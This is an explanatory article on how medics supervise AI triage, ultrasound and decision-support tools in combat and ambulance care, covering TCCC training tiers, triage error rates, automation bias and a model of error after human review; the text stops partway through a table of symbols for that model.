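# Expert supervision of AI in field medicine: what medics are asked to check, how they are trained for it, and whether they catch errors

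## Field medicine, its AI tools and the idea of an expert in the loop

Field medicine is care given outside a hospital, where staff, equipment and time are short. It includes combat care, ambulance work, disaster response and care in remote places. Medics provide much of this care. They are trained providers, usually not physicians, who work as combat medics in an army or as paramedics in a civilian ambulance service.

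Researchers and companies are now building artificial intelligence (AI) for field medicine. The software uses patterns learned from data to estimate how badly someone is hurt, read an ultrasound image or suggest a treatment. It makes mistakes, so the usual safeguard is to have a trained person check the output before it affects the patient. How well this works depends on who the person is, what they can see for themselves and how much time they have.

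### From the point of injury to the hospital

When a blast tears open a soldier's lower leg, the first help may come from the soldier himself, a comrade, a combat lifesaver (a non-medical soldier with enhanced first-aid training) or a medic. This list comes from *A Beginner’s Guide to Army Healthcare System*, a one-page table from CDMRP, a US military research funding programme.

All of them work from Tactical Combat Casualty Care (TCCC), the US military's guidelines for treating the wounded in combat. The Committee on TCCC (CoTCCC), made up largely of military physicians, physician assistants and senior enlisted personnel, keeps the guidelines up to date. The current edition, CoTCCC's *Tactical Combat Casualty Care (TCCC) Guidelines* (2026), divides care into three phases.

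Rescuers give very little treatment during care under fire. Their first instruction is to return fire and take cover. The main treatment is a tourniquet, which goes over the uniform, and as high on the limb as possible if the rescuer cannot quickly find the wound. Rescuers generally leave airway treatment until later.

Tactical field care begins once the unit has secured the area. The medic works through a fixed order: massive bleeding, airway, breathing, circulation, then heat loss and head injury. For the soldier with the torn leg, the medic exposes the wound and places a tourniquet directly on the skin, two to three inches above the bleeding. The medic then checks for two signs of shock that need no equipment: confusion or drowsiness in a casualty without a brain injury, and a weak or absent pulse at the wrist. A casualty in shock should get blood if the unit carries it and has an approved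 protocol for giving it. The medic may also have a pulse oximeter (a clip that estimates the oxygen in the blood) and sometimes an electronic monitor. The medic records findings and treatments on a paper casualty card.

In tactical evacuation care, the crew of the vehicle or aircraft reassesses every injury and everything the medic did. For many casualties, this is the first time a second trained person looks at the case.

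According to CDMRP, the next stops gradually add staff and equipment. A battalion aid station has at most a physician assistant or equivalent, with medics in support, little electricity and no surgery. A medical company adds nurses, limited X-ray and laboratory tests, but it can perform surgery only when a surgical team joins it. Field hospitals, with up to 176 beds, do the initial wound surgery, and fixed hospitals provide the care that follows. The soldier may therefore be treated by several people before he sees a physician.

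The civilian chain is shorter. A dispatcher takes the call, and an ambulance crew treats the patient at the scene according to written protocols, then hands the patient over at a hospital. A physician still supervises from a distance, through those protocols or by live contact. This is called medical direction.

The military chain of care also relies on evacuation, which in Ukraine often comes late or not at all. In *The Future of Combat Medicine* (Quinn, Elenberg and Elster, 2026), John Quinn, a medical volunteer in Ukraine, argues that medics now need skills in ultrasound, transfusion and prolonged care that used to be left to staff further from the front. He expects AI decision support to play a major role in this change. This is one expert's forecast, but it explains much of the military interest in these tools.

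### What TCCC training amounts to

People described as "trained in TCCC" can have very different levels of training. The Medical Center of Excellence's *Army Standards for Executing Tactical Combat Casualty Care (TCCC) Tiered Training* sets out four tiers for the US Army, and the Navy Bureau of Medicine and Surgery's *Tactical Combat Casualty Care Training Program* (2025) uses the same four.

| Tier | Who takes it | Certification course | Recertification in the active Army |
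|---|---|---|---|
| 1. All Service Members | Everyone without a higher tier | 6–8 hours | Every 12 months |
| 2. Combat Lifesaver | Selected non-medical soldiers, at least one per squad or crew | 40 hours | Every 12 months |
| 3. Combat Medic/Corpsman | Army medics, Navy corpsmen | 8–10 days | Every 24 months |
| 4. Combat Paramedic/Provider | Paramedics, physician assistants, physicians and other advanced providers | 8–10 days | Every 24 months for medics, 36 for medical providers |

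These lengths are for the TCCC course alone. Medics and physicians also have their professional training, so Tiers 3 and 4 can take equally long even though the people who complete them have very different abilities. Tier 1 teaches bleeding control and how to move a casualty, while Tier 3 adds airway management, transfusion, prolonged field care and the handling of mass casualties (Kramer, 2026, *NMRTC Bethesda Tests Sailors’ Expeditionary Medical Readiness During TCCC Training*). Someone with a Tier 1 certificate can confirm that a tourniquet has stopped the bleeding, but six to eight hours of first aid give them no basis for disputing a computer's reading of an ultrasound scan.

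### Triage and its two errors

Triage means sorting casualties by how urgently they need treatment or evacuation. START, a common method for mass-casualty incidents, sorts people into green (minor), yellow (delayed), red (immediate) and black (dead). The rescuer checks whether each person can walk, whether and how fast they breathe, how quickly colour returns to a pressed fingertip, and whether they follow commands.

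Undertriage means ranking a casualty as less urgent than their injuries warrant, and overtriage means ranking one as more urgent. Suppose a bus crash injures 100 people, ten of them severely. Paramedics send 25 to a trauma centre, a hospital equipped for severe injuries, and the other 75 to ordinary hospitals. Seven of the 25 are severely injured, and the other 18 have been overtriaged. The three severely injured people sent to ordinary hospitals have been undertriaged.

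The error rates for that afternoon depend on the denominator. Undertriage is 30% of the ten severely injured people, or 4% of the 75 people who went to ordinary hospitals. Overtriage is 20% of the 90 people with minor injuries, or 72% of the trauma centre's arrivals. Published rates can vary in the same way. *A prospective stepped wedge cohort evaluation of the new national trauma team*, a Swedish study of when hospitals call out a full trauma team, reports the same 50 undertriaged patients as 4.8% by one method and 53.8% by the other. A claim that an AI tool "cuts undertriage to 5%" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the denominator.

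### How accurate triage is without AI

A supervised AI tool has to improve on what field providers achieve alone, which is often far from perfect. The largest recent figures come from Ontario, Canada. *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update* (Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues, 2026) covers 281,268 injured adults between 2009 and 2020, of whom 37,174 had severe injuries. Only 36.5% of the severely injured reached a trauma centre first, an undertriage rate of 63.5%. The overtriage rate among patients with minor injuries was 12.3%, although such patients made up 52.9% of those who arrived at trauma centres. New triage guidelines in 2015 coincided with an immediate 15.2% fall in undertriage, which then rose by 2.4% a year.

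The 63.5% does not measure paramedics' judgement alone. The study counted which hospital a patient reached first, and under Ontario's rules crews were to bypass local hospitals by road only when a trauma centre was less than 30 minutes away (later up to 60 in some cases). Tillmann and colleagues list distance among the possible causes, along with unfamiliarity with the guidelines, limited experience with injured patients, and bias related to age and gender. An AI tool could help with some of these, but it could not reduce the distance.

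Triage error rates elsewhere vary widely. *The Norwegian national trauma registry* reports that in Norway in 2023, no trauma team met 254 of 1,060 severely injured patients (24.0%) on arrival. *Accuracy and influencing factors of the Field Triage Decision Scheme*, a Korean study, cites a review of 21 studies in which undertriage ranged from 1% to 71.9% and overtriage from 19% to 79%. It also quotes the American College of Surgeons' target of undertriage below 5% with overtriage of 25–30%. *A Systematic Literature Review of Trauma Systems* puts the College's tolerance for overtriage at up to 50%. By either account, the College accepts substantial overtriage in order to miss few severe injuries.

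Exercises produce much better results. *Factors affecting the accuracy of prehospital triage application and prehospital scene time* (Carenzo, Gamberini and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 full-scale disaster exercises with 1,090 simulated casualties. Participants triaged 83.6% correctly, overtriaged 12.6% and undertriaged 3.7%. But the participants were junior doctors, trainees and master's students in disaster medicine, not medics. They also read vital signs from a card around the actor's neck, and their answers counted as correct if they matched what START prescribed for those signs. The results therefore measure how well people apply START and don't show whether it suits the patient.

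*Accuracy of Triage Systems in Disasters and Mass Casualty Incidents* describes a US study of 100 injured patients in which START overtriaged 12% and undertriaged 33%. *A Qualitative Assessment of Studies Evaluating the Classification Accuracy of Personnel* summarises a study that found substantial overtriage when paramedics used START after a real train crash.

There is therefore no single human baseline. A fair test of supervised AI would compare medics with and without the tool on the same kind of casualties, and score both against the same reference standard (an agreed correct answer, such as the later hospital diagnosis).

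### Four kinds of AI output

For the supervisor, the most important feature of an AI tool is the form of its answer, because that determines what there is to check.

**A risk score from vital signs.** *Artificial intelligence in trauma care* (Bignami, Berdini and Bellini, 2026) describes a research model built on continuous monitor traces from 2,809 trauma patients. It predicts up to 15 minutes ahead that a patient will need a life-saving intervention. The score is hard to check because it is meant to warn before the signs become obvious, so a medic who examines the casualty and finds nothing wrong has not shown that the warning was false.

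Tools that assign a **triage category** are being tested. In May 2026 the US Army's 68th Theater Medical Command held an Autonomous Triage and Treatment Challenge at a training area in Poland, where soldiers and evaluators tested new technologies for sorting, monitoring and treating casualties in the field (DVIDS, 2026). Some developers put the sensors on drones or robots. A medic beside the casualty can check the category fairly directly by going through the START signs, but this uses up the time the tool was supposed to save.

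Emergency teams use a quick ultrasound examination to look for free fluid in the abdomen, which after an injury usually means internal bleeding. Bignami and colleagues report on a model that interprets these scans. In 6,650 stored images from 109 trauma cases, it detected free fluid with 94% accuracy and judged whether the scan was adequate with 97% accuracy. This too is research, and 109 cases is a small sample. With this kind of tool, a supervisor who can read ultrasound can check the model's finding against the image on the screen.

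**A treatment suggestion in words.** Kim, Chng and colleagues (2026), in *TC3-VLM*, trained a model that takes in video of a casualty scene and answers questions about it in sentences. They used 374 public TCCC videos, totalling more than 52 hours. The model scored 4.58 out of 5 for qualities such as medical accuracy and safety, but the scores came from two other language models, one of which had also generated part of the question set. The system is at the research stage, and its developers present it as a training and reference aid. A written answer is harder to check than a category because it may contain several claims, such as a drug, a dose and a sequence of steps, and any of them could be wrong.

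These examples are fairly typical of the field. Bignami and colleagues conclude that most AI systems for trauma care are still proofs of concept, with little testing beyond the data used to develop them.

### In the loop, on the loop, and expert

Most of these tools are decision support software, which gives a clinician information, a risk estimate or a recommendation and leaves the decision to the clinician. How much the clinician decides in practice depends on how the tool is used.

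With a **human in the loop**, a person must approve an AI output before it takes effect. If the software proposes a yellow triage category for a casualty, the evacuation queue doesn't change until the medic confirms it. With a **human on the loop**, the output takes effect unless a person watching stops it. The casualty enters the queue as yellow, and the medic has to notice and intervene if it is wrong. The difference shows most when the medic is busy, because a distracted medic delays a decision that needs approval but leaves an automatic one unchecked.

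Neither term implies that the human is competent. An **expert in the loop** is a human in the loop who has the clinical training to judge independently whether the output is right. Someone who can only compare the output with what the machine usually produces is not an expert in this sense, whatever their rank or job title.

Whether someone is an expert also depends on the output they are checking. A combat medic is an expert on whether a tourniquet is working but may be a novice with an ultrasound image, so the same person can be an expert in the loop for one tool and only a human in the loop for another. This distinction will matter more if Quinn is right that AI-guided pathways will help "even non-clinical responders" decide whom to treat next, because those responders could approve every output without providing an expert check.

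### What makes checking harder in the field

A hospital doctor who doubts an AI output can order another test, ask a colleague or come back in an hour. A medic can rarely do any of these, and a shortage of equipment is only one of the reasons.

Lack of time is the most obvious obstacle to checking an AI's suggestion. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), a study of US ambulance work, cites experiments in which people relied more on the AI when they had little time to look at a case before seeing its suggestion, and followed it less blindly when they had enough time afterwards. Time pressure can thus increase automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. Stress also makes checking harder. In a simulated cardiac case described in the paper, paramedics under high stress still completed their well-rehearsed checklist steps, but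 their overall performance, communication and memory of the case got worse. At least until medics have drilled it, checking an AI's output is closer to the skills that suffered than to the rehearsed steps.

The surroundings also hide signs that medics use to assess a casualty. When a medic puts a needle into the chest to release trapped air, a hiss is one sign of success, but CoTCCC warns in its guidelines that it may be hard to hear in a noisy place. Darkness hides skin colour and the small movements of breathing, and gloves make a weak pulse harder to feel. CoTCCC also cautions in the same guidelines that pulse oximeter readings may be wrong in a casualty who is in shock or very cold. If an AI tool uses those readings and a medic checks its output against the same oximeter, the output and the check will share the error and agree.

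A second opinion depends on a radio or data link, which can fail or become congested. TCCC already provides a default for some of these situations. If a tourniquet has been on for more than two hours, people with Tier 1 or Tier 2 training should not try to replace it with a dressing unless more highly trained personnel direct them to. Without that oversight, they leave it in place and keep monitoring. Medics need a similar default for when they doubt an AI output and nobody answers their call.

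Finally, medics seldom hear what happened to their patients. Under the guidelines, the medic attaches the casualty card to the patient and sends it on to the next level of care, but the guidelines don't describe any report back to the medic. A medic who rejects a correct warning or accepts a wrong one may never find out, and so has little chance to learn when to trust the tool.

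## Where the expert stands and what authority the role carries

An expert can check an AI tool before anyone uses it, beside the casualty, from a distance during treatment, or afterwards from the records. When and where the expert checks determines what they can see and what they can still change. A medic beside the casualty can examine the patient but may have only a minute to check the tool's output, much less time than a physician has when grading test answers at a desk with no patient present.

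### Before deployment: writing and judging test answers

Before developers can test a tool, experts have to decide what the right answers are. They receive questions, images and proposed answers, and either write answers or grade the proposed ones. Developers then use these answers and grades to train and score their models.

Kim, Chng and colleagues (2026) used software for much of this work in *A doctrine-grounded visual question answering dataset for Tactical Combat Casualty Care*. Their dataset, TC3-VQA, pairs still frames from public videos of combat casualty care with 1,860 questions and reference answers. TC3 is another abbreviation for TCCC, and VQA stands for visual question answering.

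The group turned doctrine into answers in several steps. A TCCC-trained physician helped choose the search terms that found 415 YouTube videos. One AI model labelled short clips with the procedure they seemed to show, such as packing a wound. A second model, without access to the first one's reasoning, checked 1,515 of these clips and did not detect the procedure in 709, which the group dropped. Software then searched military guidelines and manuals for passages about each procedure, and an AI model extracted the words that answered the question. A program accepted the answer only if it matched the source character for character. The group also allowed a more readable version if another model found that every sentence in it followed from the doctrine. Finally, six AI models voted on the label of each remaining clip, and the group kept the clips whose labels received at least three votes.

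Another 150 questions can't be answered from the frames provided. One shows a tourniquet and asks how many turns of the windlass (the rod that tightens it) stopped the bleeding. The frames don't show this, so a model should decline to answer. Of the five models the group tested, the one that recognised procedures best, with 85% accuracy, declined only 26% of these questions. A test before deployment easily exposes this fault, but a medic would struggle to notice it during treatment because an invented number looks like a real one.

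Two physicians, one of them TCCC-trained, and two medical students rated only a sample of 120 candidate items, 88 of which are in the released dataset. All four are co-authors. Each physician rated 69% of the procedure labels correct and called most of the others unclear rather than wrong. The students rated 93% and 94% correct, and accepted 23 of the 30 labels that at least one physician had questioned. Four graders are too few for firm conclusions, but the gap illustrates why it matters whether the human in the loop is an expert.

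The physicians also disagreed with each other. On questions that asked for an assessment or the next step, the TCCC-trained physician rated 92% of the quoted answers fully correct, and the other rated 59% fully correct. With only one physician of each kind, the gap may come from training or from how strict each person is. Neither rated more than 11% of answers to any type of question plainly incorrect. The graders' notes mostly concerned context that the quotation left out. For example, a rule about replacing a tourniquet with a dressing would be dangerous without the sentence on who may do it.

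AI graders missed most of the problems the physicians noticed. Three models together passed 48 of the 49 reasoning answers that both physicians had accepted, but also 35 of the 38 that at least one physician had flagged. They did better at detecting answers that belonged to a different question, rejecting two-thirds of those deliberately swapped in from other items. They rarely detected that an answer lacked something a physician would want.

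The physicians had knowledge and time but little authority. Kim and colleagues published the physicians' ratings with the dataset but did not use them to change the released labels. The physicians rated only 88 of the 431 items whose frames show the procedure, about a fifth.

This kind of check leaves much of field use untested. Much of the footage shows instruction or training rather than real combat casualties, and still frames seldom show which drug a medic gave, how much or when. Tourniquets and wound packing account for 266 of the 431 items, and surgical airways for 11. The CoTCCC guidelines in the collection date from 2021 and January 2024, so a word-for-word quotation may be out of date once the committee revises the passage. Most importantly, the test scores only the model's answers and doesn't include a medic who reads an answer under pressure and decides whether to follow it. Kim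 and colleagues say that a good score doesn't show that a model is ready for deployment.

In a smaller clinical check of the group's video model, TC3-VLM, Kim and colleagues showed two clinicians pairs of answers to 40 questions, one from a model tuned on combat care and one from the same model before tuning. The clinicians preferred the tuned answer in 52% and 78% of cases. This shows an improvement, but a preferred answer can still be wrong. The comparison also used a smaller model than the one that produced the group's best results.

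The expert who judges test answers has to know battlefield doctrine as well as medicine. In a separate analysis, an AI model found errors of doctrine in 41 of 149 answers from an untuned model, and tuning fully corrected 20 of them. Four of the 41 substituted civilian practice for combat care, and tuning corrected only one of those. One answer recommended taking the patient to hospital right after releasing trapped air from the chest, when the medic should first reassess breathing and circulation. A civilian physician might approve that answer, because hospital is usually the right next step in a city.

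### Beside the casualty

In field medicine, the AI gives the medic a triage category, warning, image reading or suggestion while they are treating someone. The medic compares it with what they can see, feel and count, then accepts it or overrides it by rejecting or replacing it. The result is a treatment, a place in the evacuation queue and an entry on the casualty card.

The best reason for putting an expert beside the patient is that the medic there knows things no one else in the chain can know. They can see that the oximeter clip has slipped off a cold finger, or that blood is soaking through the back of a jacket, out of the camera's view.

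A medic's check of the AI fails when the medic is too busy to look or no longer has the skill to judge. Kim and colleagues point out that life-saving skills fade within months of training, particularly in people who seldom use them. Medics are also most likely to want advice on procedures they rarely perform, which may be the ones where they are least able to judge the tool.

### At a distance, through medical direction

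The supervising physician decides beforehand, in a written protocol, which AI outputs a medic may act on and which require a call to a physician. During a call, the physician receives the medic's report, perhaps with images and the AI output, and gives advice or an order.

The physician's check can fail because the connection is lost. Less obviously, it can fail when the medic sends only the AI's conclusion and the readings behind it, because any sensor error can then mislead the physician as well as the AI. A useful report has to include something the tool didn't use, such as the pulse the medic feels at the wrist.

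Some physicians want this role to cover every AI output. The World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) defines "physician-in-the-loop" to mean that a licensed physician, "rather than any user", reviews all AI outputs before they affect care. A medic's approval alone would not usually meet this definition. A unit that applied it strictly would have to stop using its AI tools whenever it lost radio contact with a physician. The association accepts that AI may perform specific, well-defined tasks independently if humans remain accountable, but its definition does not treat combat or ambulance care separately.

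Sending only doubtful cases to the physician is more practical. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, a case study of software that reads prostate scans, gives a hospital example. Uncertain scans go to manual review. Users also send a case to a radiologist, and record why, if the image is poor or the software's output doesn't match it. A medic with an ultrasound probe could follow the same rule, but it works only if the medic can recognise a poor image.

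### Afterwards, in case review

The reviewer receives the tool's log, the casualty card and, ideally, the hospital's findings. The reviewer compares the tool's outputs with a reference standard, then gives the crew feedback and recommends keeping, changing or withdrawing the tool. The review comes too late to help the patient in the file, but it can protect later patients.

What a reviewer can learn depends on how the tool ran. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes silent deployment, in which software runs in the background and nobody sees its outputs during care. Reviewers can then measure its errors without exposing patients to them. When the tool runs with a human in the loop, reviewers can also study that person's edits and overrides. An override shows only that the medic disagreed with the tool, so the reviewer needs the patient's outcome to find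 out whether the medic was right.

Errors are harder to find when the medic accepts them. If a tool ranks a bleeding casualty as minor and the medic agrees, the log shows no dispute, so a reviewer who checks only overrides and complaints will miss the case. The legal scholar W. Nicholson Price II proposes that experts audit random samples of outputs, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). In field medicine, someone also has to match each output to the hospital record, which is laborious when the casualty has passed through several facilities with a paper card.

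### The conditions for real oversight, with one casualty and with ten

Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen argue in a 2026 comment in *npj Digital Medicine* that involving a clinician does not by itself amount to oversight. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises the four things they say the clinician needs: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and the practical ability to intervene. Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, describes the need for time as a need for "cognitive space". This is stricter, because a medic may have a free minute but no attention to spare.

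A medic might use a tablet that assigns triage categories using a pulse oximeter and a chest sensor. The medic could have a single casualty, or ten after a strike on a vehicle.

The medic has the same knowledge whether there is one casualty or ten, because it comes from earlier training. With one casualty, the medic only needs to know what the sensors measure and when their readings can be wrong. With ten, the medic also needs to know how the tool ranks casualties against each other and whether each reading belongs to the right person.

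Time changes the most. Suppose a medic needs one minute to count a casualty's breaths, feel the pulse and give a simple command. For one casualty, this check fits into an examination the medic would do anyway, but checking ten takes at least ten minutes, and by the end the first result may be out of date. The vital-sign model that Bignami and colleagues describe gives at most 15 minutes' warning, so a round of checks could use up most of it.

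A medic with one casualty needs authority to reject the tool's category and treat what they find. When there are ten casualties, moving one up the evacuation queue moves another down, and someone other than the medic may control the queue. The medic then needs explicit authority to change the order, or someone to call who has it.

A medic who knows that the output is wrong may still lack the practical ability to correct it. A medic pressing on one casualty's wound can't walk over to another whom the tool has wrongly ranked as minor. If the ranking took effect without approval, the evacuation vehicle may already have left with someone else.

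The medic is equally competent in both cases. If a system requires ten approvals, the medic will either delay the process ten times or quickly tap through every request. *Beyond Automation* describes the second result as formally human-in-the-loop but led by the machine in practice.

The medic can still focus the checks on casualties the AI ranked low. If the AI ranks a casualty too high, the medic usually catches the error, because they soon reach that person and see that the injury is minor. A casualty ranked too low may not get that visit, so the second look has to be planned.

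### Is a clinician's approval an adequate safeguard?

The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend approval by a clinician. Toro-Tobon (2026) acknowledges this in *Clinician in the loop* but argues against relying on such approval.

Supporters of human oversight point to the weaknesses of the software. *The 5R's of large language model‐assisted diagnosis*, a framework for hospital physicians, calls an effective human in the loop "the best way to ensure patient safety". It warns that language models can invent plausible facts, inherit biases and miss context that clinicians weigh unconsciously. The World Medical Association also wants a physician to remain responsible for diagnosis and treatment, so that someone is accountable for each decision a patient faces.

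Supporters also claim better results. Olawade, Plabon and colleagues (2026), in *Human in the loop artificial intelligence in healthcare*, conclude from a literature review that AI with human oversight outperforms both AI alone and clinicians alone. However, they did not pool the results or extract data in a standard form, and they drew on work as varied as medical imaging, patient monitoring and drug discovery. The review makes it plausible that a radiologist with time to look can improve on the software, but it is weak evidence that a medic at a roadside can do the same.

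The critics reply that approval puts the burden on someone who can't carry it. Toro-Tobon gives the example of a specialist who sees a harmless cyst on a thyroid scan where an AI tool flags probable cancer. Accepting the output may lead to unnecessary care. Overriding it means documenting the decision, reassuring the patient and risking liability if the software turns out to be right. Disagreeing therefore takes more effort and carries more personal risk than agreeing. A medic faces a similar choice when deciding whether to downgrade a casualty the tool has marked as urgent.

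Price (2026), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, argues that doctors and other providers are poorly prepared to oversee medical AI. Some faults are also hard to detect from a single case. The Regulatory Review recounts his example of software that detected pneumonia well at the hospital where it was developed but failed at others, because it had learned features of the original hospital's surroundings. A doctor looking at one X-ray could hardly have discovered that. Price wants regulators to eventually test how tools perform with minimal clinician oversight, so that the tools are safe even where medical expertise is scarce. Until then, he wants hospitals to give clinicians clear, limited checking duties, with training and support.

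In a *Lancet* article quoted in *Who's really in the loop?* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2026), Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues call this kind of oversight "symbolic reassurance". They argue that where clinicians have very many patients and little equipment, relying on a human always being available is unrealistic and may even increase risk. They are writing about low- and middle-income countries, but the description also fits a medic with ten casualties.

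A more radical objection is that the human may make the result worse. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) cites complex medical reasoning tasks on which AI alone outperformed people using the same AI. The article acknowledges that such tasks don't reflect the breadth of clinical practice. The tasks also supply the facts in advance, whereas a medic has to gather them, for example by finding the wound.

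In field medicine, the critics are right that approval can't be the only safeguard, because the conditions it depends on disappear when there are the most casualties. The medic's check is still worth keeping for faults that only someone at the scene can see. This supports Price's short-term remedy of a few clearly defined checks.

### An example of a written role description

*Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* says an institution should settle in advance who reviews an output, when, with what information, with what power to override or reverse it, and how they record the review. *From model failure to system harm* adds who escalates a doubtful case, and to whom. Checks should also be stricter where the risk is higher. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* suggests that a later audit may be enough for administrative work, while diagnosis and treatment need stronger controls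 beforehand.

The example below is for an imaginary army unit whose medic carries a tablet with several AI tools. The time limits are illustrative, and a real unit would need to test them in exercises.

| AI output | Who checks it, and how | Time limit | If nobody can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage category | The medic, from breathing, pulse and response to commands | Urgent casualties: when treatment starts. All others: 10 minutes | The tool may move a casualty up the queue, but not down |
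| Warning that a casualty is getting worse | The medic, who looks at the sensor first and then at bleeding, airway and breathing | 2 minutes | The alarm stays on, and a combat lifesaver checks for bleeding |
| Ultrasound reading | The remote physician, from the images and the medic's own findings | 10 minutes | The medic disregards a reading of "no fluid" and goes by the casualty's signs |
| Suggested drug or procedure | The medic, against the written protocol. The remote physician, if the protocol doesn't cover it | Before the medic acts | The medic follows the protocol and ignores the suggestion |
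| Draft casualty card | The medic, from memory and the casualty's visible treatments | At handover | The card travels marked "unchecked", and the receiving team examines the casualty again |

The rule for unchecked triage categories allows some overtriage to avoid leaving a badly injured person at the back of the queue. If several limits run out at once, the medic treats life-threatening bleeding first and leaves the remaining outputs marked as unchecked.

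The medic may override any output without permission, and briefly records the reason once the casualty is stable. The unit doesn't use these records to punish medics. The World Medical Association seeks the same protection for data about clinicians in general. Each month the supervising physician reviews all overrides and 20 accepted outputs chosen at random, and may suspend any tool. If the tablet fails, the medic carries on with the TCCC guidelines and a paper card.

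## How an expert catches an AI error, and how often catching must succeed

A medic with authority and a time limit may still miss a wrong output. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, name three conditions for catching errors: the error must be detectable, the person must be able to detect it, and the available correction must work. They also warn that the person can introduce new errors. Supervision therefore helps only if the errors a medic removes outweigh the ones the medic adds.

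### The steps of a check

An explosion injures several soldiers. A tablet combines drone video with readings from a finger sensor and ranks one man yellow, which means his treatment can wait. It lists a forearm wound. He is also bleeding from a groin wound that his clothing hides from the camera.

The medic first has to notice the AI's output. A heavy workload makes this much harder, especially if the category takes effect without approval, because the medic may be busy treating someone else's wound.

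The medic then needs to form their own judgement, either by examining the man now or by remembering an earlier examination. After seven casualties, it is easy to forget which one had the fast pulse. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) explain in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* that people under time pressure rely more on recognising familiar situations and on rules of thumb than on weighing the options. This lets emergency staff work fast, but it can mislead them when a case only looks familiar.

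It also matters whether the medic sees the AI's output before or after forming a judgement. Mastrianni and colleagues describe two experiments with people who were not experts in the task. In one, participants saw an AI prediction first, and those with less time stayed closer to wrong predictions. In the other, participants decided first, and those with less time were less willing to change their minds. Time pressure seems to have made people stick to whichever judgement came first. A medic who reads the AI's triage category, "yellow", before reaching the casualty may therefore examine him as someone who can wait.

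Comparing the two judgements is simple when the medic thinks "red" and the tablet shows "yellow", but harder with numbers, because people tend to compromise. Psychologists measure this with the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice divided by the gap between the advice and their first estimate. If a medic guesses that a casualty has lost 500 ml of blood, the AI estimates 1,500 ml and the medic settles on 1,000 ml, the weight is 0.5.

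Time pressure can increase the weight people give to an AI's advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology staff to estimate the share of tumour cells in images. A similar measure, their average reliance on the AI, rose from 0.48 without a time limit to 0.54 with a ten-second countdown. They worked at a computer with no patient present, so the size of the effect may differ for medics. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) also found that pathology staff relied more on the AI's advice under time pressure, and that their reliance depended less on whether the advice was close to their own estimate. A surprising output should make a medic look again, but a medic in a hurry may be less likely to do so.

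When the medic and the AI disagree, the medic needs evidence that would look different depending on which is wrong. For the man with the hidden wound, this means cutting away the clothing and looking, or feeling for a weak pulse at the wrist. For a doubtful sensor reading, it may mean moving the clip to another finger. A medic who is short of time is tempted to skip this step, and one who can't get the necessary information can be unable to do it, for example when the casualty is trapped and only one arm is within reach.

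People also tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe (confirmation bias). A medic who examines only the forearm will find the wound the tablet listed and may feel reassured. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) cites studies in which people followed wrong advice even after looking at all the information they needed to reject it, which researchers call "looking but not seeing". So a log showing that a medic opened the vital signs page doesn't prove that the medic checked the output.

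The medic now accepts the output or overrides it, often without being certain. Since an override takes more effort, a heavy workload favours approval.

Finally, the medic has to act, in this case by packing the groin wound, changing the category to red and telling whoever controls the evacuation queue. If the evacuation crew is working from an older list, the man still waits even though the medic caught the error. A medic may also see that an output is wrong and replace it with another wrong answer, for instance by blaming the man's weakness on the forearm wound.

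If a medic gets each of these six steps right nine times in ten, and the failures are independent, the whole check succeeds only 53% of the time.

### Automation bias and its two forms

Automation bias affects nearly all of these steps. Human-factors researchers divide it into omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows the machine's wrong recommendation.

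The yellow label could cause an omission error, in which the medic sees no alarm and never looks under the clothing, or a commission error, in which the medic sees the blood but leaves the man in the yellow group because the tablet put him there. Commission errors can also lead to needless treatment. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, and some patients received drugs they didn't need.

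Omission errors are particularly worrying in triage. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that automation bias is reportedly strongest when the machine classifies a case as normal. The equivalent in the field is a casualty the tool ranks as able to wait.

Experts miss AI errors partly because their attention is divided. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of human-factors studies, links automation bias to complacency, in which people monitor a machine less closely than they should. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the machine for a person's attention, as when a medic treats one casualty while a tablet ranks the others. The review found both problems in experts as well as beginners. It concludes that practice alone doesn't overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. The review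 predates current AI, but the limits of human attention haven't changed.

Reliability makes complacency worse. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are near the end of a shift. If 98 of 100 outputs are right, a medic who skips every check saves time on all 100 and does no harm on 98. If the medic never hears what happened to the other two patients, they have no reason to start checking.

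The evidence on workload is less consistent than this explanation suggests. In Lyell and colleagues' experiment with medical students, neither interruptions nor more complicated cases clearly affected automation bias. Rosbach and colleagues cite some research in which people relied on automation more under time pressure, and some in which they relied on it less. Rosbach's team also found that more experienced pathology staff relied on it less, but experience is only a partial defence. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which wrong suggestions reduced the accuracy of even very experienced radiologists from 82% to 46%.

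People can also trust a tool too little. A medic who has seen a tablet make one absurd mistake may start rejecting good outputs, which can also harm patients.

### The error rate after a human check

A simple formula combines the errors that the medic fixes with the errors that the medic creates:

Final error rate = e(1 − d·r) + (1 − e)·f·w

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
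| e | Share of AI outputs that are wrong | 0.10 |
| d | Detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that the medic recognises as wrong | 0.5 |
| r | Chance that the medic's replacement for a caught error is right | 0.8 |
| f | False override rate, the share of right outputs that the medic rejects | 0.10 |
| w | Chance that a false override ends in a wrong decision | 0.3 |

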